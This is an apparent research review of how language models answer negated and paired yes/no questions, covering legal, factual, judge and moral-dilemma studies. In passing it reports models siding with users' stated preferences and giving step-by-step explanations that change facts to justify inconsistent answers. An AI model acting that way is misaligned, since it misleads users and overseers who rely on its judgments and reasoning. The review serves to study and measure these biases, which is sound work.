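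These rates probably overstate how often models misread "not". "What is not the capital of Spain?" is such a strange question that a helpful person might take it for a typing error and answer "Madrid". This explanation fits another result less well. Models tended to give one answer most often to negated questions of a given type, and they repeated their answer to the original question more when it was also that common answer. For example, a model that usually names Paris as a city that is not the capital is especially likely to name it for France. This pattern suggests that the model doesn't reliably check its answer against what the question excludes.

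The task is also harder than a negation pair in one respect, because the model has to generate an alternative rather than just reverse a "yes" or "no".

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, used yes/no questions that are closer to negation pairs. Each of their 14,320 prompts has one or more premises containing words such as "probably", "might" or "must", followed by a question about a conclusion. For example, if Savir must be at the party, is it true that Savir will probably be there? In the negated version, the question is whether it is false. Ten of the thirteen inference patterns are valid and three are not, so "yes" and "no" are each correct for some plain and some negated questions.

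The researchers tested 29 models, mostly small ones with public weights, and turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could. Negation made the task harder even when its meaning was clear. Averaged over all models, accuracy fell from 71.0% for "Is it true that" to 58.4% for "Is it false that", and from 69.9% to 56.0% when "correct" was replaced with "incorrect".

Models were often much less accurate when a question used "not" instead of a negative prefix. The researchers compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" in otherwise identical questions. Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefixes and 33.6% with "not". The table shows four of the larger gaps.

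| Model | Accuracy with "incorrect" or "invalid" | Accuracy with "not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% |

A score of 17.5% on yes/no questions is far below chance, so Sonnet 4.6 was not guessing. Like other negative questions, "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" can be read as a request for agreement. That reading reverses the right answers, and Sonnet 4.6 would then score about 82%, close to its result with the prefixes. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity.

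"Does it not follow that" shows the same pattern. If a model answers it the same way as "Does it follow that", it gets one answer in every pair right, for a combined accuracy of 50%. The six models whose accuracy depended most on the form of the question scored between 50% and 53% on this pair. They probably interpreted this question, too, as a request for agreement. It is therefore better to use "incorrect" or "false" when writing a negation pair. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) also reports that models understand negation better when a prefix or suffix expresses it.

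Part of the answer key is also disputable. Suppose the premise is only that Savir might be at the party. Hasan and colleagues count "no" as correct when the question is whether it is true that Savir will probably be there, and "yes" when it is whether that is false. But the premise doesn't settle whether he will probably be there, so a careful reader could answer "no" to both. Asking whether the conclusion is "valid" or "invalid" avoids the problem, because an inference is one or the other. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% (rounded) on that form, compared with 85% on the true/false form. But most models did not improve. Average accuracy was 48.8% for "invalid", lower than for "false", so the disputed items cannot account for all the errors.

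Neither 2026 study tested the most capable models available by the end of that year, and switching off reasoning probably lowered the second study's scores.

### Compound claims in fact-checking

Real claims often have several parts, and a model has to apply negation to the whole combination. Denying that a drug is both safe and effective means saying that it is unsafe, ineffective, or both. A model could answer simple negation pairs coherently and still get this wrong, for instance by treating the denial as a claim that the drug is neither safe nor effective.

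Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied logical consistency in fact-checking, and the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) summarizes their work. They built three datasets from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, and measured whether models' verdicts respected logical operations such as "and", "or" and "if". Mainstream models were often inconsistent on complex queries even though they were given relevant facts, so missing knowledge cannot explain all the errors. The errors need not come from misreading "not" either, since a model can get a compound claim wrong in other ways. Further training on examples that included the relevant facts improved consistency.

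### Why models get negation wrong

The leading explanation for models' errors with negation is word association. "Birds" and "fly" occur together so often that one suggests the other, regardless of the words between them. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested this on six open-weight models with 648 pairs of unfinished sentences. One sentence in each pair contained a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and the other left it out. The models preferred the right ending in 92% to 97% of the sentences without negation but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones.

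Adding "not" did shift the odds toward the right ending in at least 95% of pairs, though often not by enough to make that ending the more likely one. When the researchers disabled attention, the mechanism that carries information between words, in the later layers of each model, accuracy on negated sentences rose by 8 to 21 percentage points. This is good evidence that those layers were restoring the associated word. These figures somewhat overstate the gain, because they come from the starting layer that worked best for each model.

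Yoon and colleagues also found that models register the negation, but attribute the failures to too weak a correction. In Gemma 3-12B, one component that helps retrieve the original answer normally directed about 37% of its attention to words such as "Spain". Negation reduced this to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17% when it repeated the original one. Doubling the effect of negation on 256 selected neurons eliminated about 41% of the repeats. Models were also more likely to repeat answers they had been confident about, as one would expect if the correction were too weak.

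A second proposal is that models see too few negated sentences in training. Kassner and Schütze suspected this, but their experiment suggests that rarity is not the whole problem and that the kind of training matters more than the number of negations. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. Its accuracy was about 90% on sentences it had seen, but only 20% on new ones that it could have inferred from the patterns. After further training to label sentences true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly.

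García-Ferrero and colleagues found that such training can also fail to teach negation in general. Training the chat model Vicuna-13B on their sentences raised its accuracy to 95.7%. When they trained it on affirmative sentences alone, it scored about 6% on negated ones, as it would if it ignored the negation. When they added sentences in which the negation covers the whole clause, such as "Kissing is not commonly done by engineers", it still scored only 34.6% on sentences in which the negation covers part of the clause, such as "Bricks are made of clay in no context".

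Yoon and colleagues achieved better transfer by training Gemma 3-12B to shift its preferences further when its original answer had been more confident. On the five datasets they left out of training, the model changed its answers 85% of the time, up from 47%, with little loss of general ability.

There is less evidence on double negatives. Hasan and colleagues tested the inference from "probably" to "not probably not": if Savir will probably come, then it is not probable that Savir won't. Models averaged 57.8% on this pattern, against 74.3% on the simpler inference from "probably" to "might". But negating the question as well lowered scores by 34 points on the double-negative pattern and 42 on the simpler one, so the extra negation did not have a larger effect on the pattern that already had two negatives. Elkins and Chun reported that open models endorsed prohibited acts 77% of the time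 under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. That is consistent with difficulty handling double negatives, but a strong bias toward one answer could also produce a figure of 100%. Double negatives can also occur in tests of stated probabilities, when a question negates a label that is already negative.

### Ruling out misreading

Comprehension tests are most useful as a control. In the hospital case, a tester could first state that the hospital's rules forbid overriding a refusal, then ask whether overriding is permissible under those rules and whether it is impermissible. A model that answers both correctly can distinguish the two words. If it then answers yes to both or no to both when asked the open moral question in the same format, misreading is unlikely to explain the inconsistency.

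Other causes would remain, including a tendency to favor one answer word. Hasan and colleagues found that even on questions without a negation, most models failed to do better than chance on both valid and invalid inferences. The smallest Qwen 3 model accepted 99.7% of the valid conclusions but rejected only 3% of the invalid ones. A model that accepts nearly everything could understand "impermissible" and still say "yes" both when asked whether an act is permissible and when asked whether it is impermissible.

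## Yes-bias, no-bias and agreement bias on factual and legal questions

A model that understands a negated question can still give same-side answers if something other than its judgment influences the reply. Yes-bias (a pull toward the word "yes"), agreement bias and sycophancy all favor "yes" when a user writes "I think this clause is valid. Is it?" To tell them apart, a tester needs questions on which they favor different answers.

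Braun's "agree" and "disagree" questions separate a preference for a word from agreement bias. The table shows the answers that each pull would produce.

| Pull | "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" | "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" |
|---|---|---|
| toward "yes" | yes | yes |
| toward "no" | no | no |
| toward endorsing the claim | yes | no |

The separation is imperfect because someone who goes along with whatever the question suggests might reply "yes, I disagree", which would look like yes-bias. To detect sycophancy, a tester can keep the question fixed and change the user's stated view, for example from "I'm sure this clause is valid" to "I doubt this clause is valid".

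Survey researchers have studied agreement bias in people for decades. Braun cites a 1999 review by Jon Krosnick, which defines it as "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question" and puts its size at around 10%. The usual explanation is social, that people may not want to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, consider whether people instead default to "yes" because they hear it more often than "no". Language models offer a partial test of that idea because they learn from text.

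### Legal questions in five wordings

Braun tested five models, the largest of which were Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-4o, on about 7,600 legal texts. The nine tasks, which included recognizing hearsay and finding void contract clauses, were in English except for one in German and one in Polish. A neutral question offered two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void". The other four wordings presented only the first option and asked whether it was right, whether the model agreed with it, whether the model disagreed with it, or "Don't you agree?" An agreement bias would make models endorse the first option more often than they chose it in the neutral question.

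They endorsed it less often in English. Changing the neutral question to a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. Some of these percentages are large because the model had seldom chosen the second option when the question was neutral. The increase was between 15 and 41 percentage points.

Four of the five models also said "no" to the "disagree" question more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral one. Braun concludes that models favor the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. However, saying "no" to the "disagree" question endorses the first option, so it is fairer to compare the "no" rate with how often the models chose the first option in the neutral question. All five models said "no" less often than that. The table shows rates calculated from Braun's English counts, with the sum deviation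 for the "agree" and "disagree" questions in the last column.

| Model | Second option (neutral) | "No" (plain yes/no) | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Sum deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 14.1% | 41.0% | 67.1% | 59.0% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20.3% | 61.5% | 41.7% | 78.4% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12.1% | 29.3% | 75.3% | 52.7% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 47.9% | 62.8% | 38.0% | 92.1% | +0.30 |
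| GPT-4o | 37.3% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 56.5% | −0.02 |

Four models have a clearly positive sum deviation, which means that they said "yes" to both questions about at least 20% to 30% of the texts. A pull toward "no" would have made the deviation negative. In English, every yes/no wording moved answers away from the first option. This may be because models are reluctant to endorse a claim put to them, or because the neutral question already favored the first option.

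For Llama 3.1-8B, the bias seems to lie in the neutral question. When asked to label liability clauses "Cap" or "Uncapped", the model answered "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246 clauses, though only half of them set a cap. The plain yes/no question raised its accuracy from 50% to 80%. This task accounts for 785 of the model's net 912 extra "no" answers in English, so most of its apparent no-bias reflects more accurate answers.

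Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. With the plain yes/no question, the number of second-option answers changed by −24% to +220% in German and by −29% to +536% in Polish. Language may not be the reason these results differ from the English ones, because the German and Polish questions asked whether a clause was void or abusive, so "yes" meant the clause was defective, whereas most of the English questions asked whether a text contained a particular provision or definition.

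Braun used only legal texts and tried only one version of each wording. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, adds that the questions always asserted the same option, so the design can't separate a preference for a word from a tendency to accept or reject that option. Asking half the questions the other way round ("Is this clause void?") would help separate the two.

Accuracy scores can hide this kind of inconsistency. *FramingQA* (2026) tested open models on law, medicine and finance questions and found that models with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency across framings of the same question.

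### Yes/no answers and rating scales

The yes/no format may itself make models' answers more negative. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models judge 210 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", while playing survey respondents with specified ages, politics and education. On a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the models' answers expressed support, compared with 60.7% when they had to answer "yes" for support or "no" for opposition. The format may have the opposite effect on people. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to say "yes" in a binary format than on a continuous scale.

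The word "no" can't explain the whole drop, because the drop remained when the models answered with digits. Support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% with the digits swapped.

A second experiment, on 213 news headlines, gave stronger evidence of a pull toward the word itself.

| Readout | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| Letters K and L, with their meanings balanced | 24.6% |
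| "Is this headline positive?" ("yes" means positive) | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" ("no" means positive) | 59.3% |

The models said "yes" to "positive" for 23.2% of headlines and to "negative" for 40.7%, a sum deviation of −0.36. Some of that shortfall may come from neutral headlines, for which "no" to both questions is a natural answer even though the prompt asked for one verdict or the other. The results with K and L also show a negative lean that doesn't depend on the word "no".

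Ratings could be biased too, so the gap between formats doesn't by itself show which one is biased. For the headlines, Lu and colleagues had human ratings to compare with. They found a systematic negative lean in the binary answers but not in the models' ratings, although the estimate for the ratings was imprecise. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, also found that a prompt's format influences answers more than the meaning of the negative response does. "No" is also usually the last option printed, a complication that Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, raises about moral questions.

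### Measuring and correcting the bias

A tester who knows the correct answers can measure bias without negated questions by making "yes" correct exactly half the time. Bhatt and Ivanova did this with about 4,150 questions and 16 open-weight models from four families. Some questions tested general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun and whether a trolley does. Others depended on a sentence of context, such as whether Chao is helping Yan if Chao is making Yan's job easier.

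Their measure of bias is the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions. It runs from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). If every question came with its negation, this would equal the mean sum deviation, because both are twice the overall "yes" rate minus one.

With no instructions or examples, all four model families leaned toward "yes" on the general-knowledge questions, but three leaned toward "no" on the questions with context. Adding a one-line instruction and two worked examples reduced the bias in three families, but moved the fourth, MPT, from a slight yes-bias to a no-bias on general knowledge. Models trained to follow instructions were less biased on average than the versions without that training.

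Bhatt and Ivanova take this mixed pattern as a sign that yes-bias in people is mainly social rather than learned from language. The pattern is only modest evidence for this, since the text models train on differs greatly from the speech children hear.

They also tested two corrections that adjust the scores (log probabilities) of "yes" and "no". The more successful one measures the average gap between the two scores on a sample of similar questions, then closes it by shifting each answer's scores by half that gap. For example, if the average score is −1 for "yes" and −3 for "no", the correction subtracts 1 from every "yes" score and adds 1 to every "no" score. This removed at least 90% of the average bias in every setting, slightly overcorrecting in two, and raised average accuracy by 1% to 7% of its original value.

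The other correction measured each model's preference between the two words without asking a question. It overcorrected in three of four settings, reversing the average bias. This suggests that much of the bias comes from how a model responds to a particular set of questions, rather than from a fixed preference for one word. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) later tested 12 open-weight models and found that response bias was also common on multiple-choice questions and on questions about whether one statement follows from another.

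The successful correction assumes that "yes" is the correct answer to half the questions. Nobody can check this for a list of disputed moral claims, but asking about both each claim and its exact denial guarantees an even split.

### Contradictions with reasons attached

Models that reason step by step before answering also contradict themselves. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and, separately, "Is Y south of X?" They chose X and Y with clearly different values, so exactly one of the two answers should be "yes". Neither question contains a negation, so misreading "not" can't cause the contradictions.

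In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is farther south than the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no", reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is farther south than the river, it incorrectly answered "no" again, reasoning that the comparison made no sense for places on different continents. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

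The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and counted a pair as evidence of bias only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, answers to similar questions had to lean toward "yes" or "no", and that lean had to favor the wrong answer to the less accurate question. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.5% met these conditions for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These rates are not comparable with simple counts of pairs answered "yes" to both questions or "no" to both, which would be higher. Ambiguous questions had inflated the earlier rates, which ran from 3.2% to 19.6% before the researchers improved their filter for such questions.

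The models' explanations usually made the problem hard to see. Often a model changed its facts to fit the answer, such as by giving a film a different release date. Those cases could arise because different wordings lead the model to recall different facts, but faulty recall can't explain the 18% of counted pairs, for the median model, in which the argument changed with no such change in the facts. Training a model to please users isn't the whole explanation either, because Llama 3.1-70B, which had no instruction training, had a higher rate (3.25%) than the instruction-trained Llama 3.3-70B (2.09%).

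These biases affect how models grade other models' work. A judge that leans toward "yes" will pass some false answers when asked whether they are truthful, and fail some true ones when asked whether they are untruthful. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 14 model judges with paired questions like these. The judges reasoned step by step about whether answers were truthful, texts were toxic, sentences were grammatical, and replies gave real help with a prohibited goal.

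Every judge contradicted itself on some pairs. The average contradiction rate was 5.7% for GPT-5-mini, the most consistent judge, and 66% for Llama 3.2 1B, which is worse than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Llama models leaned toward "yes" and OpenAI models toward "no", while Qwen models were mixed. For most judges the lean was a few percentage points, often much smaller than the contradiction rate, so a constant preference for one word probably explains only some of the contradictions.

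Results also varied widely by task. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4.3% of the grammar pairs and 70.9% of the toxicity pairs. Across the models, questions about grammar and toxicity drew more "yes" answers, and questions about truthfulness and prohibited help drew more "no" answers.

### Siding with the user

A tag such as "right?" at the end of a statement adds no facts but shows which answer the user wants. Parikh used tags to test 106 models on 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy a home. Each model judged both options separately and had to answer "yes" or "no", so a preference for one option would cancel out in the average. The table shows the average "yes" rates for three wordings.

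| Question without a tag | No tag | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same question after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Since each model judged both options, doubling a rate gives the sum of the two "yes" rates. Without a tag, the sums are 0.96, 0.62 and 1.42. A coherent model could produce any of these. "Luna is better" and "Willow is better" are contraries, so a model that considers the names equally good should reject both. It could also answer "yes" to "Should I go with…?" for both names if it considers each good enough.

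The effect of "right?" changed between model generations. For the first wording in the table, the tag raised agreement by 4 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Among Anthropic's models, it raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku and lowered it by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The effect shifted in the same direction in five of the six model families, although not steadily.

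When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, 48 of the 49 models that had shown a clear drop in agreement still showed one. Agreement had risen in other models, and most of those increases shrank, for example from 16 points to zero in Qwen 2.5-72B. Some of the apparent siding with the user in those models was therefore a habit of saying "yes".

The newer models still side with users. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often with "right?" but 48 points more often with the stated preference, so it was responding to the form of the request and not only to the user's opinion. Nearly every model also agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?", but "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be better, which a model could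 reasonably accept for both names.

The decisions were mostly low-stakes and had no right answers, so these results don't show how often models endorse false claims to please someone. A "no" also did not always mean disagreement. A human reader classified 24 of 47 longer replies that began with "no" as refusals or "it depends".

### Why the direction of the bias varies

Five of these studies tested Llama 3.3-70B, and its bias toward "yes" or "no" varied with the question. On Braun's legal texts, it answered "no" to the plain question more often than its neutral choices implied, yet it answered "yes" to both the "agree" and "disagree" questions about at least 30% of the same texts. Its answers opposed value statements more often in yes/no form than on a rating scale. It had the strongest bias toward "yes" of the judges in Hwang and colleagues' study. In Parikh's study, it answered "yes" 68%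 of the time when the question named only one option and 33% of the time when it named both.

These results are compatible because the studies used different baselines, and the same answers can look too negative against one baseline and too positive against another. Braun compared yes/no answers with a choice between named options, and Lu and colleagues compared them with ratings. Hwang and colleagues compared answers to opposite questions, and Parikh compared answers to the same question with and without a tag.

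In Parikh's data, the measured effect of adding "right?" depends on how often a model says "yes" without it. When a change of wording raised a model's "yes" rate without the tag by 10 points, its rate with the tag rose by only about 6. The tag's measured effect therefore became about 4 points more negative, even though models agreed with the tagged statement more often. With the wording "Should I go with Luna?", 81 models agreed significantly less when the tag was added, and none agreed significantly more. When the question named both options, 14 agreed less and 12 agreed more.

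The age of the models also limits comparisons. Except for Parikh's, these studies mainly tested models released in 2025 or earlier, and Parikh's results suggest that at least some forms of agreement have changed since then.

A bias measured on contract clauses therefore does not reliably predict how a model will answer a moral question, such as whether a hospital may override a refusal of treatment. A tester would have to measure the bias again on moral questions, using the same wording and readout as the test.

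## Paired moral questions

People also give mismatched answers when a survey replaces "allow" with "forbid", and researchers have measured this since 1941. Their results give a baseline for language models, which learn from human text and may reproduce the same inconsistency.

### "Allow" and "forbid" in surveys

The survey researcher Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" Another group answered the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". In the first group 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second group would forbid them, according to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*. If everyone gave an answer, 25% said "yes" to allowing and 54% said "yes" to forbidding, so the sum deviation was

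0.25 + 0.54 − 1 = −0.21.

A sum deviation equals the share of yes/yes pairs minus the share of no/no pairs. So if the two groups held similar opinions, at least 21% of people would have answered "no" to both questions.

Other researchers repeated the experiment in the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, according to CBS News. In *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (2010), Bregje Holleman combined the results of all the experiments since 1940 and found that the effect holds across questions. It is quite large on average but varies widely from one question to another.

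According to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious than "not allow" did. Hans Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed instead that the mismatch comes from indifferent people, who support neither forbidding something nor allowing it. Their four experiments with 1,008 German adults, reported in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986), supported this explanation.

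A related idea is that "yes" sounds extreme in answer to either question. People might say "yes" to forbidding the speeches only if they strongly oppose them, and "yes" to allowing them only if they strongly support them, so people with mild views would say "no" to both. In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, Holleman (2006) reports ten experiments on what the answers mean and finds that the extremeness of "yes" explains only part of the effect. Answers to "allow" questions also have less definite meanings than answers to "forbid" questions. For instance, "no" to allowing the speeches could mean that someone wants a ban or only that they withhold approval.

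Holleman concludes that people hold much the same opinion under both wordings but translate it into different answers. The wording can also affect the opinion itself, at least when people then consider arguments. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes three experiments in which 655 people read arguments for and against something, such as euthanasia. Those who considered whether to forbid it moved further from their initial view than those who considered whether to allow it.

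Someone can consistently answer "no" to both of Rugg's questions. "Should allow" and "should forbid" are contraries, so a person who thinks the government is free to do either can reject both.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, ran a similar experiment on nine models, mostly versions of Llama 2. They wrote 40 pairs of survey questions about allowing and forbidding, drew 50 answers to each question, and counted how many more answers opposed the practice under "allow" than under "forbid". This measure is the sum deviation with its sign reversed. Base models, trained only to predict text, were more likely to shift their answers than the chat-trained versions.

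It is hard to tell how much of this shift came from the two verbs. In one pair, the questions were whether voting is a privilege with limits and whether it is a fundamental right that nobody should forbid, and the second is not an exact denial of the first. All nine models also changed their answers significantly when the questions had typos or scrambled letters, which don't affect people's answers.

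### Saying "no" or doing nothing

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people and models on moral dilemmas in four studies. They asked models either to advise on a decision or to predict what a person would do. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct.

In Study 1, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, and 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on an employer (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed inaction over action, and did so more than people. Psychologists call this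 preference for inaction omission bias.

A model that often answers "no" to "Do you step in?" may be biased toward inaction or just toward the word "no". Study 2 tested this with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of a reworded dilemma, in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The table adds a second situation, in which you are already with your roommate when the call is about to start, and shows the answers that three different tendencies would produce.

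| Pull | On the call: "Do you leave to help?" | On the call: "Do you stay rather than help?" | With your roommate: "Do you stay to help?" | With your roommate: "Do you leave for the call?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toward helping | yes | no | yes | no |
| toward inaction | no | yes | yes | no |
| toward "no" | no | no | no | no |

Only the bias toward answering "no" makes a model's answers about a single situation inconsistent. A model with a strong omission bias answers coherently within each situation, although it helps the roommate in one and not in the other.

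Study 2 again found omission bias in the models. It also found that most models leaned toward "no", while people did not. Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as the exception in an earlier version of the abstract. Huang later separated several possible causes of this lean toward "no".

The omission bias was also large in questions about helping others. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

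Study 3 used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and compared the models with 491 people. 404 Media reports an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. This gap could be the difference between the overall rates of "yes" and "no", or the difference in support for an act when "yes" endorses it and when "no" does. Either way, its size equals that of the mean sum deviation, so the figures correspond to about 0.05 for people and 0.10 to 0.34 for the models.

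The models may sometimes have been coherent when they answered "no" to both questions in a pair. According to 404 Media, one question asks whether the writer is in the wrong for doing something, and the other asks whether the writer is in the wrong for not doing it. If both choices are acceptable, "no" is correct both times. But people faced the same dilemmas and showed a much smaller gap, so this would explain the models' larger gap only if models considered both choices acceptable more often than people did.

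The comparison also depends on how the questions put to people are worded. Rugg's respondents had a sum deviation of −0.21, larger in magnitude than the smallest gap among the models. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that question order and wording shift people's moral judgments too, and leaves open whether the effects are larger in models. Cheung and colleagues have good evidence that models were less consistent than people on these dilemmas, but not that people are consistent in general.

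Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find where the biases came from. Dolan reports that the version with chat training had strong biases toward inaction and toward "no". The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, which had further training on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from training models to be chatbots. Maier told Dolan that the biases arose from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should.

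A pretrained model can look unbiased because its answers are close to random, since coin tosses give a mean sum deviation of zero. Centaur's result is harder to explain this way, but Centaur learned from human choices, so we would expect it to resemble people. The comparison still suggests that further training need not produce the biases and that the kind of training matters.

Chat training does not always increase wording effects. Tjuatja and colleagues found smaller shifts in chat models, and Bhatt and Ivanova found that instruction-trained models were less biased on average on factual questions. Chat training may add a pull toward "no" mainly on moral questions, perhaps because it teaches caution about them. The evidence for this comes from a single model family.

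### Changing the situation instead of the wording

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) tests omission bias with 218 pairs of situations, because the 13 moral dilemmas in the earlier work were too few for reliable estimates about individual models. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying on the road in pain. In the first version, a friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second, the friend is about to euthanize it, and the question is whether you will stop them.

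Here yes/no means the deer should die in both versions, and no/yes means it should live. Lee and colleagues count no/no as omission bias and yes/yes as action bias, because each pair of answers leads to opposite outcomes in the two versions.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
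| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

In each of the three open-weight families, the larger model answered "no" to both questions less often than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash would rank first if only "no" answers to both questions were counted, but it had the highest rate of answering "yes" to both and was less consistent overall than two of the open-weight models.

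These rates apply to unusually difficult cases. Lee and colleagues started with 657 pairs and had a model answer each one as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept a pair only if at least two of the philosophers consistently preferred opposite outcomes. Across the eight models, the average no/no rate was about 30% on the selected pairs and 12% on a random sample of the rejected ones.

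The test can't separate omission bias from a preference for the word "no", because "no" means inaction in every question. Answering "no" to both questions in a pair can also be coherent. Someone could refuse to order a killing and also refuse to interfere with a friend's decision to carry one out, on the principle that people are more responsible for what they do than for what they allow. Many philosophers defend some version of that principle. The two questions describe different situations, so they are not a negation pair, and logic alone doesn't require opposite answers.

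Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts intended to reduce the bias. Asking for either step-by-step reasoning or a relevant moral principle before the answer lowered the average rate of no/no answers and raised the rate of consistent answers. Both prompts also produced more yes/yes answers, so some of the omission bias turned into action bias.

The other two prompts made the bias worse. One asked for a tentative answer, an argument against it, and then a final answer. The other asked the model to imagine the reverse situation before answering. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits early to inaction may use its later reasoning to justify that choice. This explanation fits the first prompt better, because the second didn't ask for an early answer.

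### "Should" and "should not"

Each prompt in Elkins and Chun's audit contained a dilemma and a proposal such as "He should rob the store." The model had to return "agree" or "disagree" first, then several scores, and finally a paragraph of reasoning. The 14 dilemmas came from seven fields, including medicine, finance and war, and concerned acts such as planting evidence on a suspect and breaking a patient's confidence to report a threat. Eight of the 16 models came from US companies, four came from Chinese companies, and four were small open-weight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

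Elkins and Chun report how often models endorsed the act, counting both agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsement. The small open-weight models, for example, had an endorsement rate of 77% under "should not", which means they agreed with "should not" 23% of the time.

| Models | Agree with "should" | Endorsement under "should not" | Agree with "should not" | Sum deviation |
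|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight | 24% | 77% | 23% | −0.54 |
| US commercial | 25% | 34% | 66% | −0.08 |
| Chinese commercial | 37% | 21% | 79% | +0.16 |

The sum deviations are Elkins and Chun's own, and two of them differ by 0.01 from the sums of the percentages because of rounding.

The mismatches on some dilemmas are much larger than the averages. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob.

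| Models | Agree that he should rob it | Agree that he should not | Sum deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight | 52% | 0% | −0.48 |
| US commercial | 40% | 2% | −0.58 |
| Chinese commercial | 25% | 59% | −0.16 |

The US models look nearly coherent on average, but they were the least coherent group on this dilemma. Averaging across dilemmas can cancel out deviations in opposite directions. On the medical dilemmas, commercial models agreed with "should" 41% of the time and with "should not" 93% of the time, so the two rates sum to 1.34, a deviation of +0.34 from the coherent total of 1.

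#### Did the models ignore "not"?

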